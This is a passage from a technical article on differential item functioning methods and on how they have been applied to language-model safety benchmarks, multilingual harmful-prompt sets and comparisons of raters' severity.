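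This conversation shows non-uniform DIF, because focal raters who rarely flag anything flagged it half as often as matched reference raters, while those who flag a lot flagged it more often. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is still exactly 1, because the differences in the lowest and highest bands cancel.

Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed a more general method in 1990. For each item the evaluator fits

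ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

where P is the probability of a flag and G is 0 for reference raters and 1 for focal raters. In practice, θ is usually a standardized total score. The group term β₂ gives the uniform shift, and the product term β₃ lets the shift change with θ. (These are the δ and γ in the earlier definition of the two kinds of DIF.) The evaluator fits the model without either term, then with β₂, then with both. Twice the rise in log-likelihood at each step follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the added term is really zero.

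For the crossing conversation, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is 0.92. The test statistic for β₃ is 9.0 (p ≈ 0.003), so logistic regression detects differential functioning that Mantel-Haenszel cannot. For the first conversation, the two methods agree. When a separate intercept for each band replaces β₀ + β₁θ, β₂ is −0.69 (−ln 2) and the test statistic is 8.3. The product term is zero because the odds ratio is 2.0 in every band.

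Simulations support using the methods this way. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) starts by noting that Mantel-Haenszel is not designed to detect non-uniform effects. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* tested three methods in 384 simulated conditions and found that logistic regression was as powerful for non-uniform DIF as the simultaneous item bias procedure, which compares average item scores among matched examinees.

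Analysts can convert β₂ to the ETS scale by multiplying it by 2.35. Many instead report ΔR², the increase in the proportion of variation that the model explains, but this is riskier because the recommended cut-offs have changed substantially. The first proposal set the boundaries for moderate and large DIF at 0.13 and 0.26, and a later one set them at 0.035 and 0.07. *Refining Effect-Size Measures* derives values of only 0.010 and 0.021 for uniform DIF. In its simulations, the new boundaries classified 63% of DIF items correctly, compared with 27% for the 0.035 and 0.07 pair. DIF reported as "negligible" under the older cut-offs may therefore be large under the new ones.

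### Likelihood-ratio tests on item response models

Logistic regression treats the total score as θ. An item response model estimates θ and the item parameters together, so it can account for a score from 20 conversations being less precise than one from 350. It can also handle raters who saw different conversations, whose raw totals are not comparable.

To test a conversation, the evaluator fits two versions of the model, one in which the conversation has the same parameters in both groups and one in which its difficulty, and perhaps its discrimination, can differ between groups. In both versions, the anchor items have the same parameters in each group, while the average θ of each group is free to vary. Suppose the log-likelihood is −5,210.4 for the first version and −5,205.1 when only the difficulty is free. The likelihood-ratio statistic is then 2 × 5.3 = 10.6 on one degree of freedom,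 with p ≈ 0.001. If freeing the discrimination as well raises the log-likelihood only to −5,204.8, the statistic for that step is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and there is no sign of non-uniform DIF.

This method requires stronger assumptions. The item curves must have roughly the shape the model gives them, and the anchors must be free of DIF. Each tested conversation also needs its own model fit, but this is rarely a serious obstacle now.

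### Testing hundreds of items at once

An evaluator who tests each of 350 conversations at the 5% level should expect about 17 false flags if no conversation has DIF. The ACT study concludes that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags may be false. Raising the threshold removes some false flags but also hides real DIF.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. With 350 conversations, a p-value would have to be under 0.00014. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a less demanding goal, which is to limit the expected share of false flags among all the flags, called the false discovery rate. It has three steps:

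1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than this limit, and flag that item and every item with a smaller p-value.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten conversations and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.018 and 0.041, with the rest above 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits for these five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure flags the first four conversations. Bonferroni, which applies a limit of 0.005 to all ten, flags only the first two and misses the worked example, whose p-value was 0.006. But among 350 conversations, Benjamini-Hochberg flags a p-value of 0.006 only if it also flags at least 41 others.

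Simulation can also provide a cutoff. Stewart and colleagues generated 5,000 sets of responses from a fitted model without DIF, keeping the group labels fixed, and used the largest simulated statistics to set a single cutoff for all items. This method accounts for the actual group sizes and the dependence between tests, but it still relies on the fitted model to describe data without DIF.

None of these corrections measures how much an item's DIF matters. In very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. In the adolescent health survey, six of the eight complaints showed significant uniform DIF between the age groups, although the difference was negligible for at least three of them. Effect sizes help identify such trivial differences, but in small samples they can make items without DIF appear to have a large effect. *Refining Effect-Size Measures* simulated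 tests with between 100 and 10,000 examinees per group. With 200 or fewer per group, about 5% of the items without DIF were significant, and most of those had an apparently large effect, since only a large estimate can reach significance when the standard error is large. An evaluator who looked only at effect size would wrongly flag even more items. It makes sense to require both a p-value that remains significant after correction and an effect large enough to matter.

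Neither requirement reliably prevents one kind of false flag. In the same simulations, with 10,000 examinees per group and very large DIF in a few items, 44% of the clean items were significant, though all of these effects were negligible in size. The share grew as the DIF in the other items grew, as one would expect if those items had distorted the matching score.

### When the matching score is biased too

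The total score used for matching includes any items that have DIF. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* explains that the total is a good basis for matching only if no items have DIF, or if DIF against one group balances DIF against the other. The paper calls both assumptions unlikely.

If four of ten conversations are 1.2 logits harder to flag for the focal group and the other six work the same way for everyone, a focal rater will flag fewer of the four than a reference rater with the same readiness to flag (θ). Matching raters on their total flags therefore pairs this focal rater with a reference rater whose θ is lower, so the focal rater seems to flag too many of the other six.

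As a rough rule, matching on all the items forces the DIF to average zero. The average true shift here is 4 × 1.2 / 10 = 0.48 logits, and everything appears displaced by that amount. The same arithmetic gives very different results for other patterns:

| Conversations with a true shift of 1.2 logits | Average shift | Apparent shift in those conversations | Apparent shift in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
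| 2 in each direction | 0 | 1.2 and −1.2 | 0 |
| 4, all in one direction | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.48 |
| 7, all in one direction | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.84 |

In the second row, the clean conversations have an apparent shift of 1.1 Delta units, which is enough for class B if the sample is large. Correcting for multiple testing will not help, because with enough raters the apparent shift becomes as statistically significant as a real one.

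Purification, which ETS reports call refinement, tries to remove the distortion. The evaluator tests every conversation, drops those with the most severe DIF from the matching score, and tests all the conversations again with the reduced score. The two-step version stops there. The iterative version continues until the list of dropped conversations stops changing. (Many analysts put the conversation under test back into the score while testing it, for the reason given earlier.)

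In the second row, dropping every conversation above 1.5 Delta units removes exactly the four with DIF, which appear at about 1.7. Matching on the other six then gives shifts of 1.2 and 0, the true values. A stricter cutoff of 1.0 would remove all ten conversations, leaving none to match on.

Purification fails in the third row. The three clean conversations appear to have the largest DIF, at about 2.0 Delta units, while the seven affected ones are at 0.8 and pass as negligible, so the evaluator drops the clean ones. In the next round, the remaining seven show no DIF relative to each other, and the three clean ones seem to be off by the full 1.2 logits. The procedure then stops, with the clean conversations flagged and the affected ones passed. Purification relies on the affected items being a minority, or at least not mostly leaning one way. It also can't detect a shift that every conversation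 shares, since no item then stands out.

Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, simulated 40 conditions to see when purification is worthwhile. Purification generally improved the results when all the DIF ran in one direction and made them slightly worse when DIF was balanced. The loss can occur because removing only some of the items whose DIF cancels out leaves the score biased toward one group. If nothing is known about the pattern of DIF, they recommend purifying, because the possible harm is small compared with the harm that a contaminated score can do.

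DIF is harder to test on short rating forms. Dropping four of ten questions raises the standard error of θ by about 29%, so matching on the remaining six is less exact. The guidance on quality-of-life questionnaires suggests that for scales with few items, it may be better to investigate the reasons for DIF qualitatively, such as by asking people how they understood the question. A safety evaluator could do the same with raters.

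### Methods that do not need named anchors

Likelihood-ratio tests have a similar weakness because someone has to choose the anchors. According to *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential item functioning* (2023), anchors that have DIF may increase the rate of false detections. Content experts can sometimes name safe anchors, such as conversations with a blatant threat that everyone should flag. But these conversations provide little information about θ, since almost every rater gives the same answer.

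*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) replaces the choice of anchors with a general principle. Suppose the evaluator estimates each conversation's difficulty separately in the two groups and takes the difference, d. These differences are known only up to a constant c, since the groups might also differ in average θ. The method chooses the c that makes the total size of the DIF

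Σ|d_i − c|

as small as possible. Statisticians call this the minimum-L1 condition. For uniform DIF in a Rasch model, the best c is simply the median of the differences.

Suppose four of the ten conversations are affected, with d = 1.2 for those four and d = 0 for the other six. Setting c = 0 leaves a total of 4 × 1.2 = 4.8, while the average, c = 0.48, leaves 5.8 and c = 1.2 leaves 7.2. The method therefore chooses c = 0, the correct value, without anyone having to specify which conversations are clean. The approach also provides confidence intervals and tests, as Wallin and Huang describe. With seven affected conversations, however, c = 1.2 leaves 3.6 and c = 0 leaves 8.4, so the method would make the same mistake as purification. It still requires the assumption that most items are clean, or something close to that, though it no longer requires assuming that particular items are.

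A related method, the lasso, fits a single model with a DIF parameter for every item and maximizes

log-likelihood − λΣ|δ_i|

where δ_i is the DIF of item i. The penalty pushes small values of δ to exactly zero, and the items with zeros serve as the anchors. The analyst has to choose λ. A large value misses real DIF and a small one flags noise. The penalty also shrinks the values that survive, so the lasso understates the size of the DIF it finds, and ordinary significance tests do not apply to its estimates without further work. Wallin and Huang add that a zero produced this way should not be taken as evidence that the item has no DIF in the population.

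A third approach gives less weight to items whose differences lie far from the rest. The software package aiDIF, by causalfragility-lab, does this for tests scored by an AI system, and it too assumes that most items are unaffected. The multiple-testing problem remains even without named anchors, and aiDIF offers the Benjamini-Hochberg correction as an option.

### Matching the method to the data

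The choice depends mostly on the kind of rating and on how many examinees there are:

| Method | Yes/no labels | Ordered ratings | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | Good for uniform DIF | Mantel's extension, which compares average scores | Simple and stable, but weak |
| Logistic regression | Uniform and non-uniform DIF | Ordinal version | Needs a penalty to keep estimates from becoming extreme |
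| Likelihood-ratio test | Best with incomplete designs and good anchors | Partial-credit or graded-response models | Only with very simple models |
| Minimum-L1 or lasso | When no anchors are known | Possible, with many more parameters | Results depend heavily on chance and on λ |

Safety ratings often use an ordered scale, such as one to five. An evaluator who reduces the scale to "safe" and "unsafe" can use any of the yes/no methods, but may lose a group difference between ratings of four and five. Thayer and Zwick (1994), in *Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items*, identify Mantel's extension of the test as one way to keep the full scale. Maeda and Lu describe an effect size for it. The evaluator subtracts the reference group's mean rating from the focal group's in each band, averages the differences weighted by the number of focal examinees,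 and divides by the standard deviation of the ratings. The boundaries for intermediate and large DIF are 0.17 and 0.25.

Suppose the focal group's mean ratings are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 points lower in three bands that hold 40%, 35% and 25% of its members. The weighted difference is −0.235. Dividing by a standard deviation of 1.2 gives an effect size of −0.20, which counts as intermediate DIF if it is statistically significant.

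Small groups limit every method. According to Maeda and Lu, each item usually needs hundreds, if not thousands, of examinees per group. *DIF detection*, a research note, describes a comparison of Mantel-Haenszel with a direct comparison of Rasch difficulties. Both methods found differences between men and women with 1,000 people in each group. When the researchers randomly cut the groups to 100, Mantel-Haenszel no longer detected the differences, but the Rasch comparison still did. This suggests trying a Rasch comparison when a rater pool is small, provided the model fits reasonably well.

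Evaluations that treat language models as the examinees have even smaller groups. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They used Mantel-Haenszel in three bands and checked it with a logistic regression that used a ridge penalty, which pulls estimates toward zero without setting any exactly to zero. They avoided fitting a separate item response model for each developer because nobody has shown that such models, or the choice of anchors for them, work with so few examinees. They also point out that language models from the same developer are related, so 21 of them provide less information than 21 unrelated models.

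Even if the models were independent, comparing 21 models with 11 would detect only very large DIF. When about two-thirds of responses pass, the standard error of the log odds ratio is roughly 0.8 logits, or 1.9 Delta units. One developer's models would need nearly five times the other's odds of passing an item for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and more after correcting for tests of several hundred items.

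## What item tests have found in model benchmarks

The main studies that run DIF tests with language models as the examinees all date from 2026. They make comparisons between languages, between developers, and between models and human students. In each study, an item is one benchmark question or prompt.

### Translated mathematics and knowledge questions

The broadest comparison of languages measures capability, not safety. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 open-weight models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on two translated benchmarks. These were MGSM, with 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a version of Global MMLU, with 400 multiple-choice knowledge questions in seven languages. A correct answer on either benchmark shows that a model can solve the problem in that language, but not whether it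 would refuse a harmful request.

The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each language (and, for Global MMLU, for each of six subject areas). They then ranked the items by difficulty in each language and used the quarter whose ranks varied least across languages as anchors. On MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test against their English versions, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

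| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Languages compared with English | 10 | 6 |
| Tested items with significant DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Mean size of the shift, ignoring direction | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

With both benchmarks pooled, the average shift changes the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. Among flagged items, the average change is about 38 points.

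This test would have missed small shifts. With 102 models, the standard error of a difference between two languages is at least 0.28 logits, so an MGSM item has to shift by about 0.63 logits before the procedure flags it, which is almost exactly the ETS boundary for large DIF. The lower rate on Global MMLU doesn't show that its items are more stable, since their average shift is larger. The rate is probably lower because nearly all the models gave the same result on many of these questions, which makes the difficulty estimates imprecise.

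STEM questions had the highest rate of DIF, at 45.1%, and humanities questions the lowest, at 23.5%. Yet Dhar and colleagues call STEM the more stable area, because the order of difficulty agrees better across languages in the sciences. Both findings can hold if STEM questions vary widely in difficulty, since a question could then shift by a logit and barely change its place in the order. The DIF rate is more useful than agreement in order for deciding which questions to inspect.

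#### Bad translations or weak models?

A flagged item may be badly translated, or the models may not have learned the Swahili expression it uses for a fraction. In the second case, rewriting or removing the item would hide a real weakness.

In Global MMLU, 69% of the tested Swahili items showed DIF, compared with 21% to 27% for the other five languages. Either limited training text or poor translation could explain this, because a language with little training text may also have fewer experienced translators. Dhar and colleagues attribute the shifts to translation and suggest retranslating or removing the items. Their evidence is statistical, though, and supports having speakers of the language review the items before anyone deletes them.

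A third explanation is that all the questions separate strong models from weak ones less sharply in Swahili. Suppose every slope is 0.6 times as steep as in English. The Rasch model fixes all slopes at 1, so it accounts for the change by moving the difficulties closer together. An easy item at −2 in English moves to −1.2 and seems 0.8 logits harder in Swahili, while a hard item at 2 moves to 1.2 and seems 0.8 logits easier. Anchors that only move the scale up or down would not remove this pattern. When Dhar and colleagues fitted models with free slopes, the slopes agreed poorly across languages, so the assumption of equal slopes is doubtful here.

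#### Anchors chosen from the same data

An appendix to the paper calls matching on ability "ill-defined" in this setting because the language itself changes how well models perform. The anchors replace matching with the assumption that items with steady ranks have not shifted.

The paper concludes that the instability is specific to certain items, not language-wide. But its method could not have detected a language-wide effect, because a shift shared by every item changes the ability estimates without changing the ranks.

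The reported rates also exclude the anchors, which are the steadiest quarter of the items. If the MGSM anchors are free of DIF, about 36% of all 250 items have it, compared with the reported 48%. Under the same assumption, the figure for Global MMLU is about 24%.

Ranks are probably steadiest at the two ends of the scale, where items lie further apart and can move in only one direction. The anchors may therefore include many very easy and very hard items, whose difficulty estimates are the least precise. Repeating the analysis with another method of fixing the scale, such as the minimum-L1 condition, would show how much the results depend on this choice.

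### Harmful requests in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to safety. It used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts, most of them asking for something harmful, each in ten languages. The examinees were 61 configurations of 16 models from five developers, with up to four sampling settings per model. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each of the roughly 1.9 million answers was safe.

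Their model gives the log-odds of a safe answer as

α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Here θ is the model's safety in English and δ is the change in its safety in another language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the general difficulty of the language is γ, and the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language is τ, which is the DIF. The slope α varies between prompts, and δ, γ and τ are all zero in English.

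Here too, the responses alone can't show whether Swahili prompts are harder or all the models are less safe in Swahili, so the prior distributions the researchers chose determine the answer. Comparisons between models in the same language don't have this problem.

In one such comparison, English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Grok's answers were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A model that doesn't understand a request may appear to refuse it, so the researchers used another model to check for signs of incomprehension. These appeared in only about 2% of Grok's answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, and excluding those answers left a gap of at least six points. On XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, English was again the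 least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations.

#### What the prompt-specific gaps consist of

Among the non-anchor prompts, 44% were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The figures for the other seven languages were between 17% and 27%. Zhang and colleagues then looked for causes, which makes their study more informative than most.

Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across all prompts, but it mattered more for the largest gaps. Six of the 50 largest came from severe mistranslations, while only about two poor translations would be expected among them by chance. For example, the Bengali version of a question about stealing cars turned a slang term into a phrase about warming the car up.

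That one question accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ, in seven different languages. When an item shows large gaps in so many languages, the English version may also be part of the problem. Perhaps its slang triggers refusals unusually reliably. The model cannot represent this because it fixes τ at zero in English. When the researchers refitted it with each of the other languages as the reference, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 entries on average. This is far more than chance would produce, but changing the reference language would still noticeably change which prompts were chosen for repair.

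Some gaps may be cultural. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with excellent translations and extreme values of τ, and attributed 12 of the extreme values to a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers. Without similar judgements of prompts that have ordinary values of τ, it is hard to know whether 12 out of 30 is unusually high.

The judge could also cause some of the large gaps. Zhang and colleagues had Claude and Gemini models judge a sample of the same answers. The judges disagreed on 17.7% of the answers to the 100 prompts with the largest gaps, and on 9.8% of the rest. So some extreme values probably reflect answers that are hard to judge, although the overall correlation between τ and disagreement was only about 0.10.

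#### When the anchors are contaminated

The researchers first tried standard purification, but it left no anchors because hardly any prompt behaved the same way in all ten languages. They instead excluded the prompts that almost every configuration passed or failed, and used the 40 remaining prompts with the least evidence of DIF as anchors. They used a prior that keeps τ close to zero for these anchors, rather than fixing it at exactly zero.

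To check this choice, they simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The table shows what share of the 40 chosen anchors actually had it:

| Prompts with DIF | Half harder, half easier | All harder | Mixture resembling the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

If half the prompts have DIF and all of it makes them harder, choosing anchors from the data is worse than choosing them at random. Purification fails in the same way when the DIF in most of the affected items runs in one direction. This is also a reason for caution about the MGSM result, where almost half of the tested items had DIF, even though Dhar and colleagues chose their anchors by a different rule.

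The last column is more encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't fully validate the method, because they drew the simulated gaps from estimates that already depended on their anchors. Tests that match on total scores gave mixed support. With logistic regression, the anchors showed less DIF than other prompts, but on average they still had non-uniform DIF in three of the nine languages. Mantel-Haenszel gave no usable result for about a third of the prompt-language combinations.

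### Models from two developers

A prompt may also favor one developer's models. Stewart and colleagues tested for this using the HELM Safety leaderboard's published results for 81 models on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. Two language-model judges had scored each answer, and the researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks.

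HarmBench was the only one of four candidate datasets with enough failures to analyze. Models passed between 92% and 94% of the items in the other three. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found similarly high scores, with 67 of 77 models above 95% on a set of adversarial dialogues from Anthropic. An item response model can still rank such models, but DIF tests on individual prompts have almost no failures to compare. Suppose three of the 32 models from OpenAI and Anthropic fail a prompt. Even if all three were among Anthropic's 11, that split would occur by chance 3.3% of the time, which is far from significant when testing hundreds of prompts.

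On HarmBench, OpenAI's 21 models passed 86.6% of the items on average and Anthropic's 11 passed 88.9%. The number of items with DIF depended heavily on how the researchers matched the models:

| Ability used for matching | Mantel-Haenszel | Logistic regression | Mantel-Haenszel, no correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all 398 usable items | 13 | 17 | 94 |
| Separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright prompts | 1 | 2 | 50 |
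| Separate scores for seven kinds of harm | 2 | 5 | – |

Contextual prompts place a request inside a longer scenario, and copyright prompts ask the model to reproduce protected text. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the flags under the single score mostly came from adding these different behaviors together.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a benchmark has 300 direct requests and 100 copyright prompts. Models from developer P pass 95% of the direct requests and 65% of the copyright prompts, while models from developer Q pass 85% and 95%. Both developers' models pass 350 items, so their total scores make them look equally safe. But P's models have an advantage of 1.2 logits on every direct request and a disadvantage of 2.3 logits on every copyright prompt, so all 400 items show large DIF even though none is defective.

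The drop from 13 flags to one or two does not prove that this happened on HarmBench. If one developer had trained its models especially hard on one kind of request, matching on the score for that kind would remove the real difference along with any false flags. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this. Nearly all the flags that remained under the seven scores were on cybercrime prompts, which may reflect a real difference in how the two developers treat such requests.

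The drop also looks less complete in the last column. Without the correction, narrower matching reduced the number of flags from 94 to 50, which is still more than the 20 or so expected by chance. Some item-level differences between the developers therefore seem to remain, but each is too small to pass the strict cutoff.

The same study compared 48 models that are available only through their developers' services with 33 whose weights are more openly available. The first group passed 77.6% of the items and the second 50.7%, yet no item had significant DIF after correction. This would be expected if the first group is simply safer on this benchmark. However, when groups differ this much, fewer models in one match the ability of models in the other, which makes DIF harder to detect.

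### Safety scores mix several traits

Stewart and colleagues also found evidence against relying on the single score. They fitted statistical models with one or more traits and measured how well each predicted held-out responses. The best single-trait model had an average log-loss of 0.322, where lower is better, compared with 0.258 for a model with separate traits for direct, contextual and copyright prompts. The copyright trait was the least correlated with the other two, at 0.45 and 0.60. The researchers explain that whether a language model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized that text in training.

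Scores mix more traits across benchmarks than within one. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with over 5,000 items. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two together explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

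Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behavior. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and the two main refusal benchmarks ranged from −0.77 to −0.67. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

A total that adds HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard can give the same score to a model that refuses almost everything and one that refuses almost nothing. An evaluator who matches models on that total and compares a strict developer's models with a lenient one's will find DIF on nearly every item, in one direction for the harmful requests and in the other for the harmless ones. Reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard makes the total coherent, but it then measures strictness rather than safety.

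It's less clear how many traits there are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard at least two as well established and the third as less certain. The factors also match how the benchmarks were scored. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal group, a classifier and a text-similarity measure scored the two in the truthfulness group, and simple string matching scored the two in the contextual-harm group. Some of the apparent difference between traits may therefore come from the scoring methods. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help separate trait differences from scoring differences.

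Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for MultiJail, where a single factor dominated and models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. On XSafety, the evidence for a single factor only just met their threshold. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because MultiJail contains mostly direct harmful requests, with no copyright tasks, truthfulness questions or separate set of requests that a model should answer. A single total score may be a reasonable basis for matching models on a narrow benchmark but a poor one on a broad suite, so an evaluator should check how many traits the benchmark measures before testing for DIF.

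### Chatbots compared with students

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared chatbots with people on two tests. One was a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 students, and the other was the 40-question quantitative part of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots took each test 20 times, giving 120 sets of answers per test. For each question, the researchers matched chatbots with people who had answered the same number of other questions correctly.

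Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test. Compared with students of the same overall ability, chatbots did better on four of the ten flagged chemistry questions and worse on six. Two chemistry experts thought the chatbots were good at applying formal rules and avoiding common misconceptions, such as the belief that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. They attributed the chatbots' weaker results to incomplete diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. These explanations seem plausible, but the experts knew which group each question favored and reviewed no unflagged questions.

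Mantel-Haenszel flagged far more questions, 17 in chemistry and 29 on the entrance exam. It disagreed with logistic regression about which group was favored on all 20 questions that both methods flagged. Noise is unlikely to explain this, which suggests that the group labels were reversed in one of the analyses. Students answered the sixth chemistry question correctly 92% of the time and chatbots 48%, although the two groups had similar averages on the whole test. Mantel-Haenszel found that this question favored chatbots, while logistic regression found that it was harder for them. The logistic regression result fits the figures, so that method's directions are the ones to trust.

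Zeinfeld and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times, so that any flag would be false. Logistic regression produced no false flags on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged three questions in 16% to 22% of the runs, and scores on these questions were almost unrelated to scores on the rest. The researchers advise excluding such questions before testing for DIF. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many questions in 2% to 10% of the runs, which is roughly what a 5% significance level should produce, though the researchers regard it as excessive.

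### Models are not independent examinees

DIF tests assume that, once ability is known, one examinee's answer to an item gives no information about another's. Twenty runs of the same chatbot, as in the study with 120 chatbot "students", clearly violate this assumption. The problem affects every study in which models are the examinees, because versions of a model share training data and many models descend from the same base model.

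A model's ancestry is not always obvious from its developer's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models, 36 of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Their list also includes models from Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek whose names show that they build on Meta's Llama. Two of the entries they checked appeared to be the same model under different names.

The effect on a standard error follows from a formula for clustered samples. If m related models have a correlation of ρ between their responses after accounting for ability, they carry as much information as

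m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11, treating each developer as one cluster gives:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, OpenAI | Effective number, Anthropic | Standard error of a DIF estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 11 | 0.8 logits |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 1.0 logits |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 logits |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 logits |

The correlations are illustrative, since none of these studies estimates them for individual items. Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly doubles the standard error. Testing more versions from the same developers hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 when ρ is 0.2. For the chatbots that took the school tests, a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same model would make 120 sets of answers equivalent to about seven independent ones.

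If OpenAI's models share a behavior that makes them fail a certain prompt, then those 21 models do have DIF on it, even though they are clustered. The clustering is a problem for the broader claim that the prompt is biased, or that the developer's approach to safety explains the difference. Any two developers will differ on some prompts, just as any two schools differ on some exam questions, and data from only two developers cannot show whether their difference is unusually large.

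The usual checks don't account for dependence among models or among chatbot runs. Stewart and colleagues set their cutoff using simulated models that respond independently once their ability is fixed, so the cutoff doesn't allow for habits that real models share. They warn that clustering may have inflated the number of flags under the single score. The placebo test with students has the same flaw, because the randomly chosen students were independent of each other and the chatbot runs were not. A fairer placebo would pick six students and copy each one's answers 20 times, with some random variation. Randomly splitting the models in half and comparing the estimates doesn't help either, because related models end up in both halves and make the results look more reproducible than they are.

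Zhang and colleagues tested for the effect of near-duplicates. Estimates of θ differed by an average of only 0.044 logits between two settings of the same model, compared with 0.465 between different models with similar rates of unsafe answers. The 61 configurations come from 16 models, so they are much closer to 16 examinees than to 61, and a standard error that treats all 61 as independent could be about half its proper size. When the researchers refitted the statistical model with one configuration per language model, the ranking by safety hardly changed, and English was the least safe language for six of the 16. But six of the 16 are versions of Gemini and four are versions of Grok, so even 16 overstates the number of independent cases.

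Habits shared by related models affect comparisons between languages somewhat less. In the MGSM study, the same models answered both versions of each item, so subtracting one version's difficulty from the other's cancels any habit that related models share in both languages, but not a weakness they share only in Swahili.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping one model per family and repeating the analysis, or by resampling whole families instead of individual models when calculating standard errors. The evaluator can also shuffle the group labels between families and count how often the shuffled data produce a difference at least as large. These methods are sound, but they need many families. With three developers in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, however many models each developer contributes.

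## Estimating how strict each rater is

When people score a model's answers, the evaluator also has to allow for some raters being stricter than others. John Michael Linacre's many-facet Rasch model (1989) estimates each rater's strictness from the ratings, so the evaluator can subtract it before comparing models.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The formula is

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

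The left side compares the probabilities of two neighboring ratings, such as 4 and 3 on a five-point scale. The right side has four terms:

- θ_n is the position of the thing being rated, such as the safety of one answer or of a whole model.
- δ_i is the difficulty of item i. Here an item is one question on the rating form, and a high value means that high ratings on that question are hard to get.
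- α_j is the severity of rater j.
- τ_k is the threshold between ratings k − 1 and k. As Eckes explains, it is the point on the scale where the two ratings are equally likely.

With a single yes/no question, the evaluator can set δ and τ to zero, which leaves θ − α.

Suppose a form has three ratings, "unsafe", "borderline" and "safe", with thresholds at −1 and 1. A rater of severity 0 rates an answer at θ = 0.5 on a question of difficulty 0. The log-odds of "borderline" against "unsafe" are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and those of "safe" against "borderline" are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The rater therefore chooses "unsafe", "borderline" and "safe" with probabilities of 12%, 55% and 33%. For a rater one logit stricter, the probabilities would be 33%, 55% and 12%.

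Severity always means a tendency to give low ratings, so its practical meaning depends on what a high rating means. On a safety scale, a severe rater rejects more answers. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, higher ratings mean more hateful, so a severe rater flags fewer comments, and most people would call that rater lenient. Reporting that a rater "approves less" or "flags less" is less likely to mislead than reporting severity alone.

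### How severity can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, model X is safer than model Y, but a strict rater judges X and a lenient one judges Y:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (θ) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Severity of its rater (α) | 1 | −1 |
| Log-odds of approval (θ − α) | −0.2 | 1.2 |
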